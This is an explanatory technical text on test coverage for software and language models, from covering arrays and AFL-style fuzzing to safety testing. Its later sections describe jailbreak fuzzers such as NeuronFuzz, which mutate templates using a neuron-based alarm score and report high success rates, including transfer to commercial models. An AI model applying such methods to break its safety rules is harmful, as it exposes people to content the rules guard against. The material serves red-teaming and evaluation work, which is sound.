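The factors with the most values set the minimum number of tests. There are 12 × 10 = 120 pairs of task and language, and each test can include only one of them, so covering all pairs takes at least 120 tests. For triples, the attachment factor raises the minimum to 12 × 10 × 5 = 600. With six factors, 6-way testing means testing every possible combination.

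Finding the smallest array is a hard mathematical problem, so most programs produce one that is only fairly small. In a common greedy approach, the program repeatedly adds the test it can find that covers the most new combinations. NIST distributes a free tool, ACTS, that builds arrays for t up to 6 and accepts exclusion rules.

Random tests also cover most combinations, but covering the last few takes many more tests. In an example from the NIST guide, 151 tests cover every three-way combination of values for ten factors with four values each, while random generation needs more than 900. The array is more valuable to a team that wants to report trying every combination on its list than to one that can tolerate a few gaps.

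### Turning rows into prompts

A row of the array is only a description, such as "refund, Welsh, voice note, slang, fifth message, personal account", so somebody has to write a prompt that fits it. *ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) automates this step for safety tests of chatbots. Its three factors are 14 categories of harm (such as financial crime or animal abuse), six writing styles (such as slang or role-play) and five persuasion techniques (such as citing an expert), which give 420 combinations.

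For each combination, a GPT-3.5 model writes one or more prompts. It can look up 20 earlier prompts in each harm category that drew unsafe responses, and it is given three examples of the requested style and persuasion technique. It can also search the web for recent news, because existing test sets had gone out of date. For example, one had 839 entries about drugs but mentioned fentanyl only once. The program sends each prompt to the chatbot under test, and another model judges whether the response is safe.

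Ugarte and colleagues report that their prompts produced nearly twice as many unsafe responses as an existing fixed set did in the same number of tests. Coverage may not explain the whole difference, because the new prompts were also more topical and imitated prompts that had worked before.

The conversion from row to prompt can also go wrong. One published example of an "unsafe" prompt cites child psychologists and asks how to discipline a child without physical or emotional abuse, which is a reasonable question. A program that sends this prompt and marks the combination of child abuse and appeal to authority as covered has not actually tested it. A person or a second model should check that each prompt has the properties in its row, and regenerate it if it doesn't.

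ASTRAL's three factors are few enough to test in full. A fourth factor of ten languages would raise the total to 4,200 combinations, though 140 tests might still cover all pairs. *STELLAR* (2026), which has more features, does not attempt full coverage and uses 4-way combinations for its comparison method.

### Measuring what a test set covers

Many teams already have a set of tests or a log of conversations, and want to know what is missing from it. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues (2013), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, proposed measuring the combinations in any existing set, whether or not it came from a covering array. Combinatorial coverage is the share of all possible t-way combinations that appear in the set:

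CCₜ(D) = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|

Here Dₜ is the set of t-way combinations in the data and Uₜ is the set of all valid ones. Lanus and Freeman illustrate the formula with four animals:

| Animal | Hair | Live birth | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | no | yes | ocean |
| Wolf | yes | yes | woods |
| Otter | yes | yes | ocean |
| Owl | no | no | woods |

There are three ways to choose two of the three features, and each choice has four combinations of values, which makes 12 pairs. The animals include 10 of them, so the coverage is 10/12, or 0.83. One missing pair is hair without live birth, which among living animals occurs only in the platypus and the echidnas. The other is living in the ocean without bearing live young, which is true of most ocean fish. The measure gives these gaps equal weight, although the second covers far more animals.

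To compare two sets of data, researchers use set-difference coverage, the share of combinations in set A that are absent from set B:

SDCCₜ(A \ B) = |Aₜ \ Bₜ| / |Aₜ|

Suppose a classifier trained on the four animals will be used on orcas and cod. Those two animals have five distinct pairs, and one of them (ocean without live birth) is absent from the training data, so the value is 1/5 = 0.2. In the other direction, the value is 6/10 = 0.6, because six of the ten training pairs never occur among orcas and cod. Only the first value measures how many of the pairs in the new inputs are missing from the training data.

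In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) tested whether pairs of factor values missing from the training data predict errors. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits and ran it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether that digit usually contains a closed loop, how much ink it uses, and its position on a map of visual features that another network had learned. An image counted as uncovered if any of its six pairs of values was absent from the upright images.

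| Rotation | Covered images | Accuracy | Uncovered images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 9,839 | 96% | 161 | 81% |
| 30° | 9,625 | 76% | 375 | 51% |
| 45° | 8,317 | 49% | 1,683 | 18% |
| 90° | 6,848 | 21% | 3,152 | 9% |

The network did much worse on uncovered images at every angle, so a tester with time for only a few hundred images would be wise to start with those. But most of the errors were on covered images, because there were far more of them. At 15 degrees, the figures imply about 390 errors on covered images and 30 on uncovered ones. Even at 45 degrees, covered images account for about three quarters of the errors.

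The result also depended on the choice of factors. Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error when they left out the map position. Rotation was causing the errors, and the other three factors did not reflect it, since rotating a digit barely changes its ink or its loops.

The link between coverage and fault detection is better established in ordinary software. Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 test sets for open-source programs and found that the share of value combinations a set covered was a valid predictor of how many faults it detected.

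### The evidence that few factors cause most failures

Covering all pairs or triples is worthwhile only if failures depend on small combinations. The main evidence comes from studies that counted how many conditions had to hold before a reported failure appeared. The NIST guide collects six of these studies, and the table gives the share of failures that needed no more than the stated number of conditions.

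| System | 1 factor | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors | 5 factors | 6 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | | |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | | |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 100% | |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% | 100% | |

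No failure in these studies needed more than six factors to trigger it, and NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, a web page updated in 2025, reports that nobody has since found one that does. NIST concludes that covering all 4-way to 6-way combinations can be "effectively exhaustive". Covering only pairs is often not enough. It would have exposed 97% of the medical-device failures but only 53% of those in the collision-avoidance software.

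Some of the data are weaker than the table suggests. In *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, Kuhn calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive" and notes that researchers planted the collision-avoidance errors. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo analysed 329 error reports for the NASA database, but the medical-device study could use only 109 of 342 recalls because the others lacked enough detail to count the conditions. If complicated failures are harder to describe, the excluded recalls might include a higher proportion of them. The browser and server researchers, however, counted doubtful conditions as necessary, which would make some failures look more complicated than they were.

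The guide suggests that the pattern arises because programs decide what to do at branches, such as "if the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300", and most branches test very few variables. In 7,685 branches from aircraft software, 74% involved one variable and 98% involved at most three. The observed failures tended to need more variables than the branches did, possibly because testing and use remove the simple faults first.

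The same studies offer little support for the idea that rare combinations cause most failures. Failures in the medical devices, which were already on sale, were easier to trigger than those in software still under development. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo warn against assuming that failures in finished products always come from rare combinations. They cite the USS Yorktown, a warship that was disabled when a zero in a single database field crashed its network.

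### Whether this carries over to language models

All six studies date from 2001 to 2006 and concern conventional software. A language model computes its answer from the whole prompt, using billions of learned parameters. It has no short list of branches that would limit a failure to a few factors, so the usual explanation for the NIST pattern doesn't apply.

The number of factors in a chatbot failure also depends on how the tester defines them. In a conventional program, the factors are often settings or input fields that exist in the code, but the tester invents them for a chatbot. One team might treat "misspelt Welsh" as a single factor value and another as a combination of two. The rule that failures involve at most six factors can't be tested until someone settles on a list, and a team can make almost any failure count as a single factor by defining one that fits it.

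Random outputs complicate the count further. Suppose the railway assistant promises too large a refund in 1% of ordinary conversations, 2% of those in Welsh, 2% of those with a voice note and 20% of those with both. The combination makes the failure much more likely, but the failure also occurs without it. The studies of ordinary software examined which conditions were necessary for a failure. Here a tester has to compare failure rates, which takes many more runs.

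*TestifAI* (2026), a method for testing networks on images with several kinds of alteration, notes that earlier combinatorial tests of deep learning aimed for variety and coverage and did not model how interactions affect behaviour. Those aims are reasonable, because a covering array spreads a team's tests across its factor list even if nobody knows how many factors the failures involve.

Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, give some direct evidence that a small array can find much of what a full test would. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo multiple-choice questions and changed the order of the four options. Of the 24 possible orders, they used six new ones, chosen so that any three options appeared in every possible order relative to one another. A question failed if the model chose a different option in any of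 the six.

The failure rate varied from 21% of marketing questions to 98% of algebra questions. The model had answered only 21 of the 100 algebra questions correctly in their original order, about what guessing would achieve, so many of its choices may have been close to arbitrary. In four subjects, the researchers also ran all 23 other orders. The six orders were enough to reveal 78%, 88%, 90% and 100% of the failures revealed by the complete set.

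Chance could have affected this comparison. The researchers noticed that the model's answers sometimes varied even when the order stayed the same, but they counted every change as a failure. If each run had a 5% chance of differing at random, about 26% of questions would fail with six runs and about 69% with 23 runs, even if order had no effect. Repeating the original question several times would show how much of the change comes from order rather than chance. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest including each combination more than once in future arrays.

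Testers can also use the model's internal features in place of factors they choose themselves. *RACC* (2026) identifies features inside a language model that correspond to safety-related concepts, then measures how many pairs of concepts a test set activates together. This could reveal a combination that no tester had thought of, but it requires access to the model's internals. The tester also still needs to check the model's answer, because a pair of active features only describes the input.

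### Generating inputs from rare regions

Most covering arrays treat common and rare combinations alike. *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) introduces CIT4DNN, a method that targets rare ones. The method starts with a generative model, a network trained to produce images like those in a data set. The model represents each image as a short list of numbers, which might capture features such as the slant or thickness of a handwritten digit. Across the data set, each number roughly follows a bell curve.

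The researchers divide each number's range into 20 intervals of equal probability and treat the intervals as factor values. They then build a covering array of triples, requiring each complete list of numbers to lie in a chosen region of the bell-shaped distribution. For a rare region, they choose lists whose distance from the centre is unusually small or large. The generative model then turns each list into an image.

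Random sampling is a poor way to reach such regions. For handwritten digits, it produced 1.5 billion samples in an hour. Only 158,000 were in the rarest region, and it covered 88% of the triples. CIT4DNN covered all the triples with about 16,100 tests in 74 seconds.

Dola and colleagues gave each image to two networks trained on the same data. They counted a fault if the networks chose different classes or, for steering and aircraft headings, gave sufficiently different answers with opposite signs. The table compares a central region containing 99% of the distribution with a rare region containing about 0.01%. The rates are calculated from the published counts.

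| Images | Faults in central region | Rate | Faults in rare region | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 768 of 14,658 | 5% | 3,145 of 16,073 | 20% |
| Clothing | 4,341 of 17,777 | 24% | 4,953 of 18,366 | 27% |
| House numbers | 5,537 of 29,702 | 19% | 7,320 of 29,717 | 25% |
| Aircraft on runways | 1,739 of 13,504 | 13% | 2,626 of 15,446 | 17% |
| Simulated driving | 1,567 of 26,028 | 6% | 1,559 of 26,071 | 6% |

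These tests address the question directly because, unlike accident reports, they also count the rare inputs that caused no fault. Rare images produced more faults per test in all of the five data sets except driving. The increase was nearly fourfold for handwritten digits and modest for the other three. In every data set, most of the rare images caused no disagreement.

Disagreement between the two networks is an imperfect oracle, and it may be less reliable in the rare region. The researchers checked that images from the central region looked realistic, but the published check did not cover the rarest region. Some digits there may be so distorted that people would also disagree about them, in which case neither network's answer can be called a mistake. Like any differential test, this one also misses cases where both networks make the same mistake.

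For handwritten digits, images from the central region would still cause more faults in use than rare images, despite their lower fault rate. Multiplying each region's probability by its fault rate gives about 0.05 for the central region and 0.00002 for the rare one, a ratio of more than 2,500. The calculation is rough because a covering array doesn't sample images in proportion to their probability, but the gap is too large for that to reverse the order. A team would test the rare region to find unusual faults quickly, or because some of them could be severe.

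All five data sets contain images. The method needs a generative model whose distribution closely matches that of real inputs, and "rare" means rare in the model's distribution. The numbers in its lists are also unlabelled, so a tester may struggle to explain what the failing images have in common.

### Auditing tests of agents

The factor list is harder to write for agents, which are language models that use tools, for example to search contacts, send emails or transfer money. Their failures can depend on the order of several steps. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) developed SafeAudit to look for situations that existing safety tests of agents leave out.

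SafeAudit uses a language model to list sequences of tool calls that a real user might need and explain how each could go wrong. For example, a search might return two people with the same name, and the agent might silently pick one. The agent might also use an account number that has gone out of date since an earlier step, or fail to check that a payment went through. The model then turns each pattern into specific cases by varying the user's job, the business setting and how much freedom the user gives the agent. The users in these cases have no bad intentions. The main experiments used 25 patterns per environment, with 20 cases for each pattern.

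To decide whether a case was new, Chen and colleagues first turned each case in an existing test set into a short safety rule that prevented the failure. They reduced the rules to a compact list and added them one at a time to the agent's instructions. If the agent still behaved unsafely in a generated case after receiving all the rules, they counted that case as uncovered. Across three existing test sets and 12 environments, more than 20% of the generated cases were uncovered.

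This kind of coverage measures whether fixing the known failures would also fix the new ones, which is closer to what a developer wants to know than the share of combinations covered in a list. But a case can remain unsafe because the agent ignored an adequate rule, and the judge, another language model, can be wrong. The percentage also depends on the generator, since one that wrote more harmless cases would get a lower figure from the same test set. Chen and colleagues show that the generator kept finding uncovered cases as they increased its budget, but they do not claim to have listed every unsafe pattern.

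### When a covered combination still hides a failure

A coverage report records what the team tried, but when outputs are random, the team will often try a combination that can fail without seeing it fail. Suppose the railway assistant promises an excessive refund in 30% of conversations that combine Welsh, a refund request and a voice note. If an array includes this triple once, the team has a 70% chance of missing the failure, and the report will show the triple as covered either way.

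If the runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. To make that chance at least 95%, the team needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.3 this gives 8.4, so the team needs nine runs. Eight would give a 94.2% chance, and nine give 96.0%. Rarer failures require many more:

| Failure rate for the combination | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
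|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |

These figures assume a perfect judge. If the judge detects only 90% of real failures, the chance of detecting a failure in any one run falls from 30% to 27%, and the number of runs needed rises from nine to ten.

Sending the same prompt nine times may not be enough. If the 30% failure rate comes from certain wordings that always fail, the team still has a 70% chance of finding nothing. Writing a new prompt for each run restores the 96% chance of finding a failure, if the wordings are a fair sample. The team can also vary the other factors, but the failure rate may then change.

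Running a 600-test array nine times takes 5,400 runs, but some of that repetition is unnecessary. The assistant has only 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations of writing style, conversation length and account, so each appears an average of about 17 times in 600 tests. Each combination of task, language and attachment, however, appears exactly once. Those triples need extra runs, starting with the ones where a failure would do the most harm.

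One failure can also hide another. Suppose the team uses an array of 120 tests to cover all pairs, with the five kinds of attachment spread evenly. Each pair of task and language appears once, so 24 of those pairs appear only with a voice note. If the assistant can't open voice notes and apologises instead, the team learns nothing about how it handles those 24 pairs, even though the array covers them. The team should fix the fault, or replace the voice notes with another attachment, and run the 24 tests again.

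When a test fails, any of the 15 pairs or 20 triples it contains might have caused the failure. Lanus and Freeman mention locating arrays, which include extra tests to help tell these combinations apart.

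## Fuzzing and what its feedback rewards

A team can write out a whole covering array before running any tests, but in feedback-guided fuzzing, the results of earlier tests determine which inputs come next. A program called a fuzzer makes small changes to inputs, runs them, and keeps those that a feedback signal marks as promising. The original fuzzer, which Miller and colleagues built in the early 1990s to test the reliability of Unix programs, tried random inputs without feedback. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a popular later fuzzer that uses feedback, has found security holes in web browsers, image processors and the OpenSSH library.

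### Seeds, mutations and feedback

AFL repeats a short loop:

1. The tester supplies one or more starting inputs, called seeds, such as a valid image file. The fuzzer puts them in a queue.
2. The fuzzer picks a seed from the queue and decides how many variants of it to make.
3. It mutates the seed, for example by flipping a bit, changing a number or deleting a block of data.
4. It runs the program on each variant and records what happens.
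5. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the variant as a finding. If the program doesn't crash but the variant reached something new, the variant joins the queue as another seed. The fuzzer throws the rest away and returns to step 2.

AFL adds code to the program under test to record which branches each input takes and roughly how many times. An input counts as new if it takes a branch that no earlier input took, or takes a known branch a clearly different number of times. Running a loop twice instead of once counts as new, but running it 102 times instead of 101 does not.

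### A harmless discovery and a fault

A hypothetical ticket program reads two characters. The first is S for a sale or R for a refund, and the second is the number of passengers. The refund branch divides the payment by the number of passengers, and the program's author forgot that somebody might enter zero. The fuzzer starts from the seed S2 and changes one character at a time.

| Input | What the program does | New branch? | Crash? | What the fuzzer does |
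|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | Sells a ticket to nobody | no | no | discards it |
| R2 | Splits a refund between two people | yes | no | keeps it as a seed |
| R0 | Divides by zero | no | yes | saves it as a finding |

Coverage feedback detects that R2 reached a new branch, even though R2 didn't crash. It doesn't detect R0's failure, because R0 reached no new branch. The oracle, which here is the crash, detects that failure.

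The fuzzer needs both signals to find this fault. R0 is two changes away from S2, and each change is harmless on its own, so this is an interaction failure. With only the crash signal, the fuzzer would discard R2 along with S0 and keep changing single characters of S2 indefinitely. If it had only coverage feedback, it would keep R2 but then discard R0, the one input that crashed. A covering array of pairs would also have found the fault if the tester had listed zero as a value.

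Selling a ticket to nobody is arguably a fault too, but a crash oracle doesn't detect it. Many memory errors don't crash a program either, so testers often add a detector such as AddressSanitizer, which stops the program when it reads or writes memory it shouldn't. This makes the oracle stricter but doesn't change the coverage signal.

### AFLFast and seldom-run paths

AFL spends much of its time on inputs that follow paths it has already tried. A path is the set of branches an input takes, with a rough count of how often it takes each one. *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2016) reports how many generated inputs followed each path through nm, a tool that lists the names defined in a program file. After ten minutes, about 30% of the paths had been followed by only one input each, while the busiest 10% had been followed by between 1,000 and 100,000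 each. Statisticians can use the number of paths seen only once to estimate how much a search has missed.

The most frequently executed paths were often the ones that reject invalid files, because a small random change usually breaks a valid file and another seldom repairs it.

Böhme and colleagues illustrate the waste with a program that reads four characters and crashes only on "bad!". The program checks the characters in order and stops at the first wrong one. Suppose the fuzzer picks one of the four positions at random and replaces the character there with one of 256 possibilities. The chance of turning "bill" into "ball" is 1/4 × 1/256, or 1 in 1,024. "Ball" reaches a new branch without crashing, so the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for finding the third character. An input with no correct characters can reach the crash in four such steps.

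| Method | Approximate number of inputs |
|---|---|
| Random four-character words | 4.3 billion |
| 65,536 variants of every seed | 262,000 |
| A few variants at first, then more if needed | 4,100 |

Most of the saving comes from coverage feedback. The rest comes from not spending 65,536 variants on a step that takes about 1,000.

AFLFast, their modified version of AFL, applies this idea and also favours seldom-run paths. The number of variants it makes from a seed is

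p = min((α/β) × 2ˢ / f, M),

where s is the number of times the fuzzer has already chosen that seed and f is the number of generated inputs that have followed the same path. AFL's own rating of the seed is α, β is a constant that keeps the early numbers small, and M is an upper limit. If the fuzzer has chosen two equally rated seeds ten times each, 2ˢ is 1,024 for both. A seed whose path 16 inputs have followed then gets 64 times the base amount α/β, while one whose path 512 inputs have followed gets only twice that amount.

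In eight 24-hour runs on nm, AFLFast found nine previously unreported vulnerabilities. AFL found only six of them, taking about seven times as long on average. A separate team tried both fuzzers on 150 programs from a hacking competition and found that AFLFast exposed errors 19 times faster on average. In one run, though, AFL found four errors that AFLFast missed, while AFLFast found seven that AFL missed.

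These results are ten years old, and the preference for rare paths may not fully explain them. Lemieux and Sen (2017) note in *FairFuzz* that AFL's creator matched AFLFast on some programs just by skipping AFL's slow first stage, which changes every part of a file in order. AFLFast also postpones that stage.

### FairFuzz and seldom-run branches

FairFuzz, another extension of AFL, counts inputs per branch instead of per path. It takes the number of inputs that have reached the least-visited branch and rounds it up to a power of two to set a limit. A branch counts as rare if the number of inputs that have reached it is at or below this limit. For example, if 17 inputs have reached the least-visited branch, the limit is 32.

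The fuzzer then picks a seed that reaches a rare branch and identifies which bytes must stay unchanged for mutated inputs to keep reaching it. This addresses a weakness in AFL, which may produce a keyword that an XML parser requires by chance and then corrupt it with the next mutation. In six programs, protecting those bytes increased the share of randomly mutated inputs that reached the target branch by a factor of three to ten.

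Lemieux and Sen compared FairFuzz with three versions of AFL on nine programs, with 20 runs of 24 hours each. FairFuzz usually covered new branches fastest. After 24 hours it was clearly ahead on two programs, and a newer version of AFLFast was ahead on one.

Much of what FairFuzz discovered was harmless. In the XML parser, it triggered 39 of 57 kinds of error message, compared with 33 for AFL. An error message is usually the correct response to malformed XML, so these behaviours were mostly new but correct.

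The crash results were mixed. All the fuzzers found crashes in only two of the programs:

| Share of runs that found a crash | AFL | AFL without its first stage | Newer AFLFast | FairFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| readelf | 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| c++filt | 85% | 100% | 100% | 25% |

On c++filt, FairFuzz covered nearly the same lines of code as the other fuzzers but found far fewer crashes. Many of the crashing inputs were longer than 20 kilobytes, and FairFuzz rarely produced inputs that long. It ignores the number of loop iterations when determining what is rare, so its feedback may not have rewarded longer files. A long input and a short one can take exactly the same branches, so branch coverage doesn't show that the long ones are missing.

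### Rare in the fuzzer and rare in use

AFLFast and FairFuzz treat a path or branch as rare if few of the fuzzer's own inputs have reached it. Most of the fuzzer's inputs are broken files, so the code that rejects broken files runs often and the code that handles valid ones runs rarely. Users mostly open valid files, so a path that AFLFast treats as rare may be common in ordinary use, such as the path a holiday photograph follows.

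Unusual values can also follow a frequently executed path. A sale to nine passengers may be uncommon at the ticket office, but the program above handles it in the same branch as a sale to two, so the fuzzer would discard S9. Favouring rarely executed paths therefore leads a fuzzer to rare combinations of input values only where the program has separate branches for them. A tester who wants rare combinations for their own sake has to count the values directly.

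Language models make this difference much larger. A chatbot runs nearly the same instructions, on different numbers, whether the question is in Latin about a harp or in English about the next train. A handful of prompts would cover most of the branches in the software that runs the model, and a fuzzer guided by branch coverage would then find almost no new branches to reward.

### Does more coverage mean more bugs?

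Even in conventional software, coverage is only a proxy for finding bugs. A fuzzer can't find a bug in code it never runs, but running the code may not reveal the bug.

Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, measured how well code coverage serves as a proxy for bug finding. They ran ten fuzzers, including AFL, AFLFast and FairFuzz, on 24 programs, with 20 repetitions of 23 hours each, and used AddressSanitizer to detect bugs. Software and then two engineers sorted the resulting 341,595 bug reports into 235 distinct bugs. The fuzzers found no bugs in seven of the programs.

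Coverage and the number of bugs found were very strongly correlated. But the ranking of fuzzers by coverage agreed only moderately with their ranking by bugs found, with a rank correlation of 0.49 (1 would be perfect agreement). For pairs of fuzzers that differed significantly on both measures, the fuzzer with higher coverage found fewer bugs on 10% to 15% of programs.

These findings are compatible. Fuzzers tend to find more bugs as they cover more code, but slightly higher coverage is weak evidence that one fuzzer finds more bugs than another. Similarly, students who study longer tend to get better marks, but ranking them by hours studied won't give the same order as ranking them by marks, especially if many of them studied for similar lengths of time.

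In July 2026, Madadi, Lee and colleagues showed in *In Bugs We Trust?* that bug counts are themselves an inconsistent way to rank fuzzers. They repeatedly split a set of test programs into random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half and compared the two rankings. Coverage rankings agreed strongly between halves, but bug rankings agreed only weakly on data from the 2022 study and moderately on Magma, a collection of programs with known bugs put back in.

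In the 2022 data, coverage on one half of the programs predicted the bug ranking on the other half better than bug counts did. On Magma, coverage and bug counts predicted it about equally well. Bugs are scarce, so a few lucky finds can change a fuzzer's rank. Some of the disagreement in 2022 was therefore probably noise in the bug counts, and coverage is a more reasonable way to compare fuzzers than the earlier result suggested.

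This evidence applies to whole fuzzing campaigns. It doesn't make any single new branch suspicious, since the vast majority of inputs that reach one are harmless. It also concerns C programs whose bugs a memory-error detector can find. A similar argument for language models would need a coverage measure that tracks their failures, which are seldom crashes.

### Using a judge's verdict as feedback

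Language-model fuzzers mostly look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. The seed is usually a template, which is text that surrounds a harmful request. The fuzzer rewords, shortens or expands the template and sends the result to the model. A judge decides whether the reply breaks the rules, and the fuzzer favours templates that have worked. The evolutionary search in *STELLAR* is related to this method.

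The judge's verdict is both the oracle and the feedback. A yes-or-no verdict rewards violations but not novelty or near misses. Xu, Roslan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronFuzz*, point out that this leaves the search with little guidance on well-protected models, which refuse nearly every prompt. The fuzzer in the ticket program had the same problem when crashes were its only feedback, because nothing marked R2 as progress. A graded score would reward closeness to a violation, but two flat refusals might still receive the same score.

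Judging is also slow, because the model has to write a reply to every candidate prompt. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, a judge-guided tool called LLM-Fuzzer needed 180 to 304 replies for each question on which it succeeded.

### Using neurons as feedback

NeuronFuzz, which Xu and colleagues published in August 2026, uses the model's internal activity as feedback. They recorded the activity of the model's neurons on thousands of harmful and harmless requests, including pairs that placed a harmful and a harmless request in the same template. They selected the neurons that were consistently more active for harmful requests and trained a small classifier on their activity. The classifier gives each prompt an alarm score between 0 and 1, and a high score means the neurons are responding as they do to a harmful request.

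The fuzzer keeps the harmful request fixed, changes words in the template and favours versions that lower the score. It can read the score before the model generates a reply, so it only needs one to check the final candidate. Two other models judge that reply, and people settle any disagreement.

Xu and colleagues call the classifier a "SafetyOracle", but it supplies feedback and doesn't decide what counts as a violation. A harmless question also scores near 0, so the reply still has to be judged. When they put 4,000 harmful requests into templates, the successful jailbreaks averaged between 0.49 and 0.63, depending on the model, and the failed ones between 0.91 and 0.97. The score therefore separates promising prompts from unpromising ones quite well.

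The main test used 100 harmful questions and five models whose internals the researchers could inspect. The table shows the share of questions for which each method found at least one working template.

| Model | Original templates | LLM-Fuzzer (judge) | NeuronFuzz (alarm score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 18% | 93% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 97% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 36% | 100% | 100% |
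| Gemma-4-E4B | 4% | 49% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0% | 48% | 96% |

The alarm score made little difference on models that a judge-guided fuzzer could already break. It helped most on the last two models, where successes were scarce and the judge's verdicts were least informative. NeuronFuzz was also faster, taking 51 to 73 seconds per success against 98 to 134 for LLM-Fuzzer. These times exclude preparing the classifier, which took about 18 minutes per model.

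LLM-Fuzzer and NeuronFuzz differ in more than their feedback, so Xu and colleagues also changed one part of NeuronFuzz at a time. They used GPT-OSS-20B and allowed 100 rounds of mutation instead of the usual 20:

| Feedback | How the fuzzer chose words to change | Questions with a success |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no verdict | at random | 4% |
| Alarm score | at random | 21% |
| Alarm score | by their effect on the score | 99% |

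The graded score helped even when the fuzzer changed random words, but most of the improvement came from also using the score to choose which words to change. Judge feedback can achieve more than 4%, since LLM-Fuzzer also used verdicts and succeeded on 48% of questions with the same model. LLM-Fuzzer rewrites whole templates, which may be a better kind of mutation when the feedback is poor.

A tester needs full access to a model to compute the score, but the resulting templates can work on other models. Xu and colleagues developed templates on two open models and tested them on six others available only through an online service. The best-scoring template succeeded on an average of 44% of questions across the six, from 17% for Grok-4.5 to 85% for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

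NeuronFuzz rewards prompts for coming close to a known kind of violation. A separate rule for choosing seeds spreads some effort to less-explored templates, but the alarm score does not reward novelty. The tool is therefore good at finding new ways to make a model do something its developers have already forbidden, but it would not keep a prompt just because it made the railway assistant answer in rhyme.

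### Coverage inside a language model

Other researchers have tried to apply coverage to neural networks. The simplest version, neuron coverage, is the share of neurons whose activity rises above a threshold on at least one test. It rewards new activity inside the network, whether or not the output is wrong.

Neuron coverage has almost no room to rise in a language model. In the experiments for *RACC* (February 2026), the starting sets of harmful prompts already activated about 99% or more of the neurons in each of three models. Some other measures of neuron activity, such as which neurons are most active or how varied their values are, still had room to rise. The study averaged five neuron measures and compared the result with its own approach.

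To determine what counts as new, RACC first records the model's internal state as it processes each of 100 harmful prompts. It then uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the 64 directions along which those states vary most. Some of these directions correspond to recognisable subjects, such as weapons or deception. RACC measures how well a set of tests covers these directions, including how many the tests activate, how strongly, and in what combinations.

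The researchers started with a set of harmful prompts, added various kinds of prompts, and measured how much coverage rose. The figures are averages over three models on two collections of harmful prompts, SorryBench and ORBench.

| Prompts added | Neuron measures, SorryBench | Neuron measures, ORBench | RACC, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | 8.8% | 7.9% | 5.8% | 11.0% |
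| Reworded copies | 7.8% | 21.7% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Harmless requests | 21.6% | 43.3% | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 9.6% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 17.9% |

A fuzzer that used the neuron measures as feedback would favour harmless requests over successful jailbreaks. RACC rewards the jailbreaks and gives almost no reward for the harmless requests, so it is better feedback for a team looking for jailbreaks.

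Still, harmless requests are new to a set that contains only harmful ones, so the neuron measures were not exactly wrong to count them as new. RACC treats them as invalid tests because its purpose is to check whether a model refuses harmful prompts. A team looking for unexpected behaviour in everyday use might want those requests, since faults such as calculator hacking turn up in ordinary traffic. These results don't show whether the team would find many faults by following neuron activity.

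RACC rewards novelty within a region defined by known kinds of harm, so it partly combines the two aims. When the researchers drew 100 prompts from ten categories of harm instead of two, RACC's average score rose by 52%, while the neuron measures rose by 1%. In another test, they used each measure to prioritise batches from a pool of attack prompts, 70% of which had failed. Halfway through, the RACC variants had selected 110 to 115 successful attacks on average, compared with 89 for the neuron measures.

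A high score doesn't mean that anything went wrong. In one set, the prompt that added most to RACC's count of pairs was a reasonable question about how the model protects user data from hackers. It activated 24 directions at once, and therefore 276 pairs.

RACC's experiments ranked and selected existing prompts but did not use the coverage measure to guide mutations. A fuzzer could use it that way by keeping each prompt that raised coverage and sending every reply to a judge. This would restore AFL's separation between the search for new coverage and the detection of failures. The fuzzer might make progress on models that refuse nearly everything, since two refused prompts can activate different directions. But it would explore only the directions in which the original 100 harmful prompts differed. A polite request for a refund on a late train would probably add little coverage, even if the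 assistant promised double the fare.

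## Using a model to search for departures

A fuzzer changes inputs it already has, so its findings depend heavily on its seeds. In model-guided search, a language model writes whole new requests, and scores of the target's replies guide what it writes next. The model could write a polite request for a refund on a late train as easily as a jailbreak, and which it writes depends mostly on which replies score highly.

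### The basic loop

Most of these systems repeat four steps:

1. A language model, the generator, writes a batch of requests.
2. The target model answers them.
3. A scorer, usually a third model, rates each answer for the behaviour the team is looking for.
4. The software updates the generator so that it writes more requests like the high-scoring ones.

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tried this on a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also wrote the questions, and a smaller model rated how offensive the replies were. At first the researchers skipped the fourth step. They gave Gopher the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and collected half a million questions. About 3.7% drew an offensive reply, for a total of 18,444 failures without any handwritten questions.

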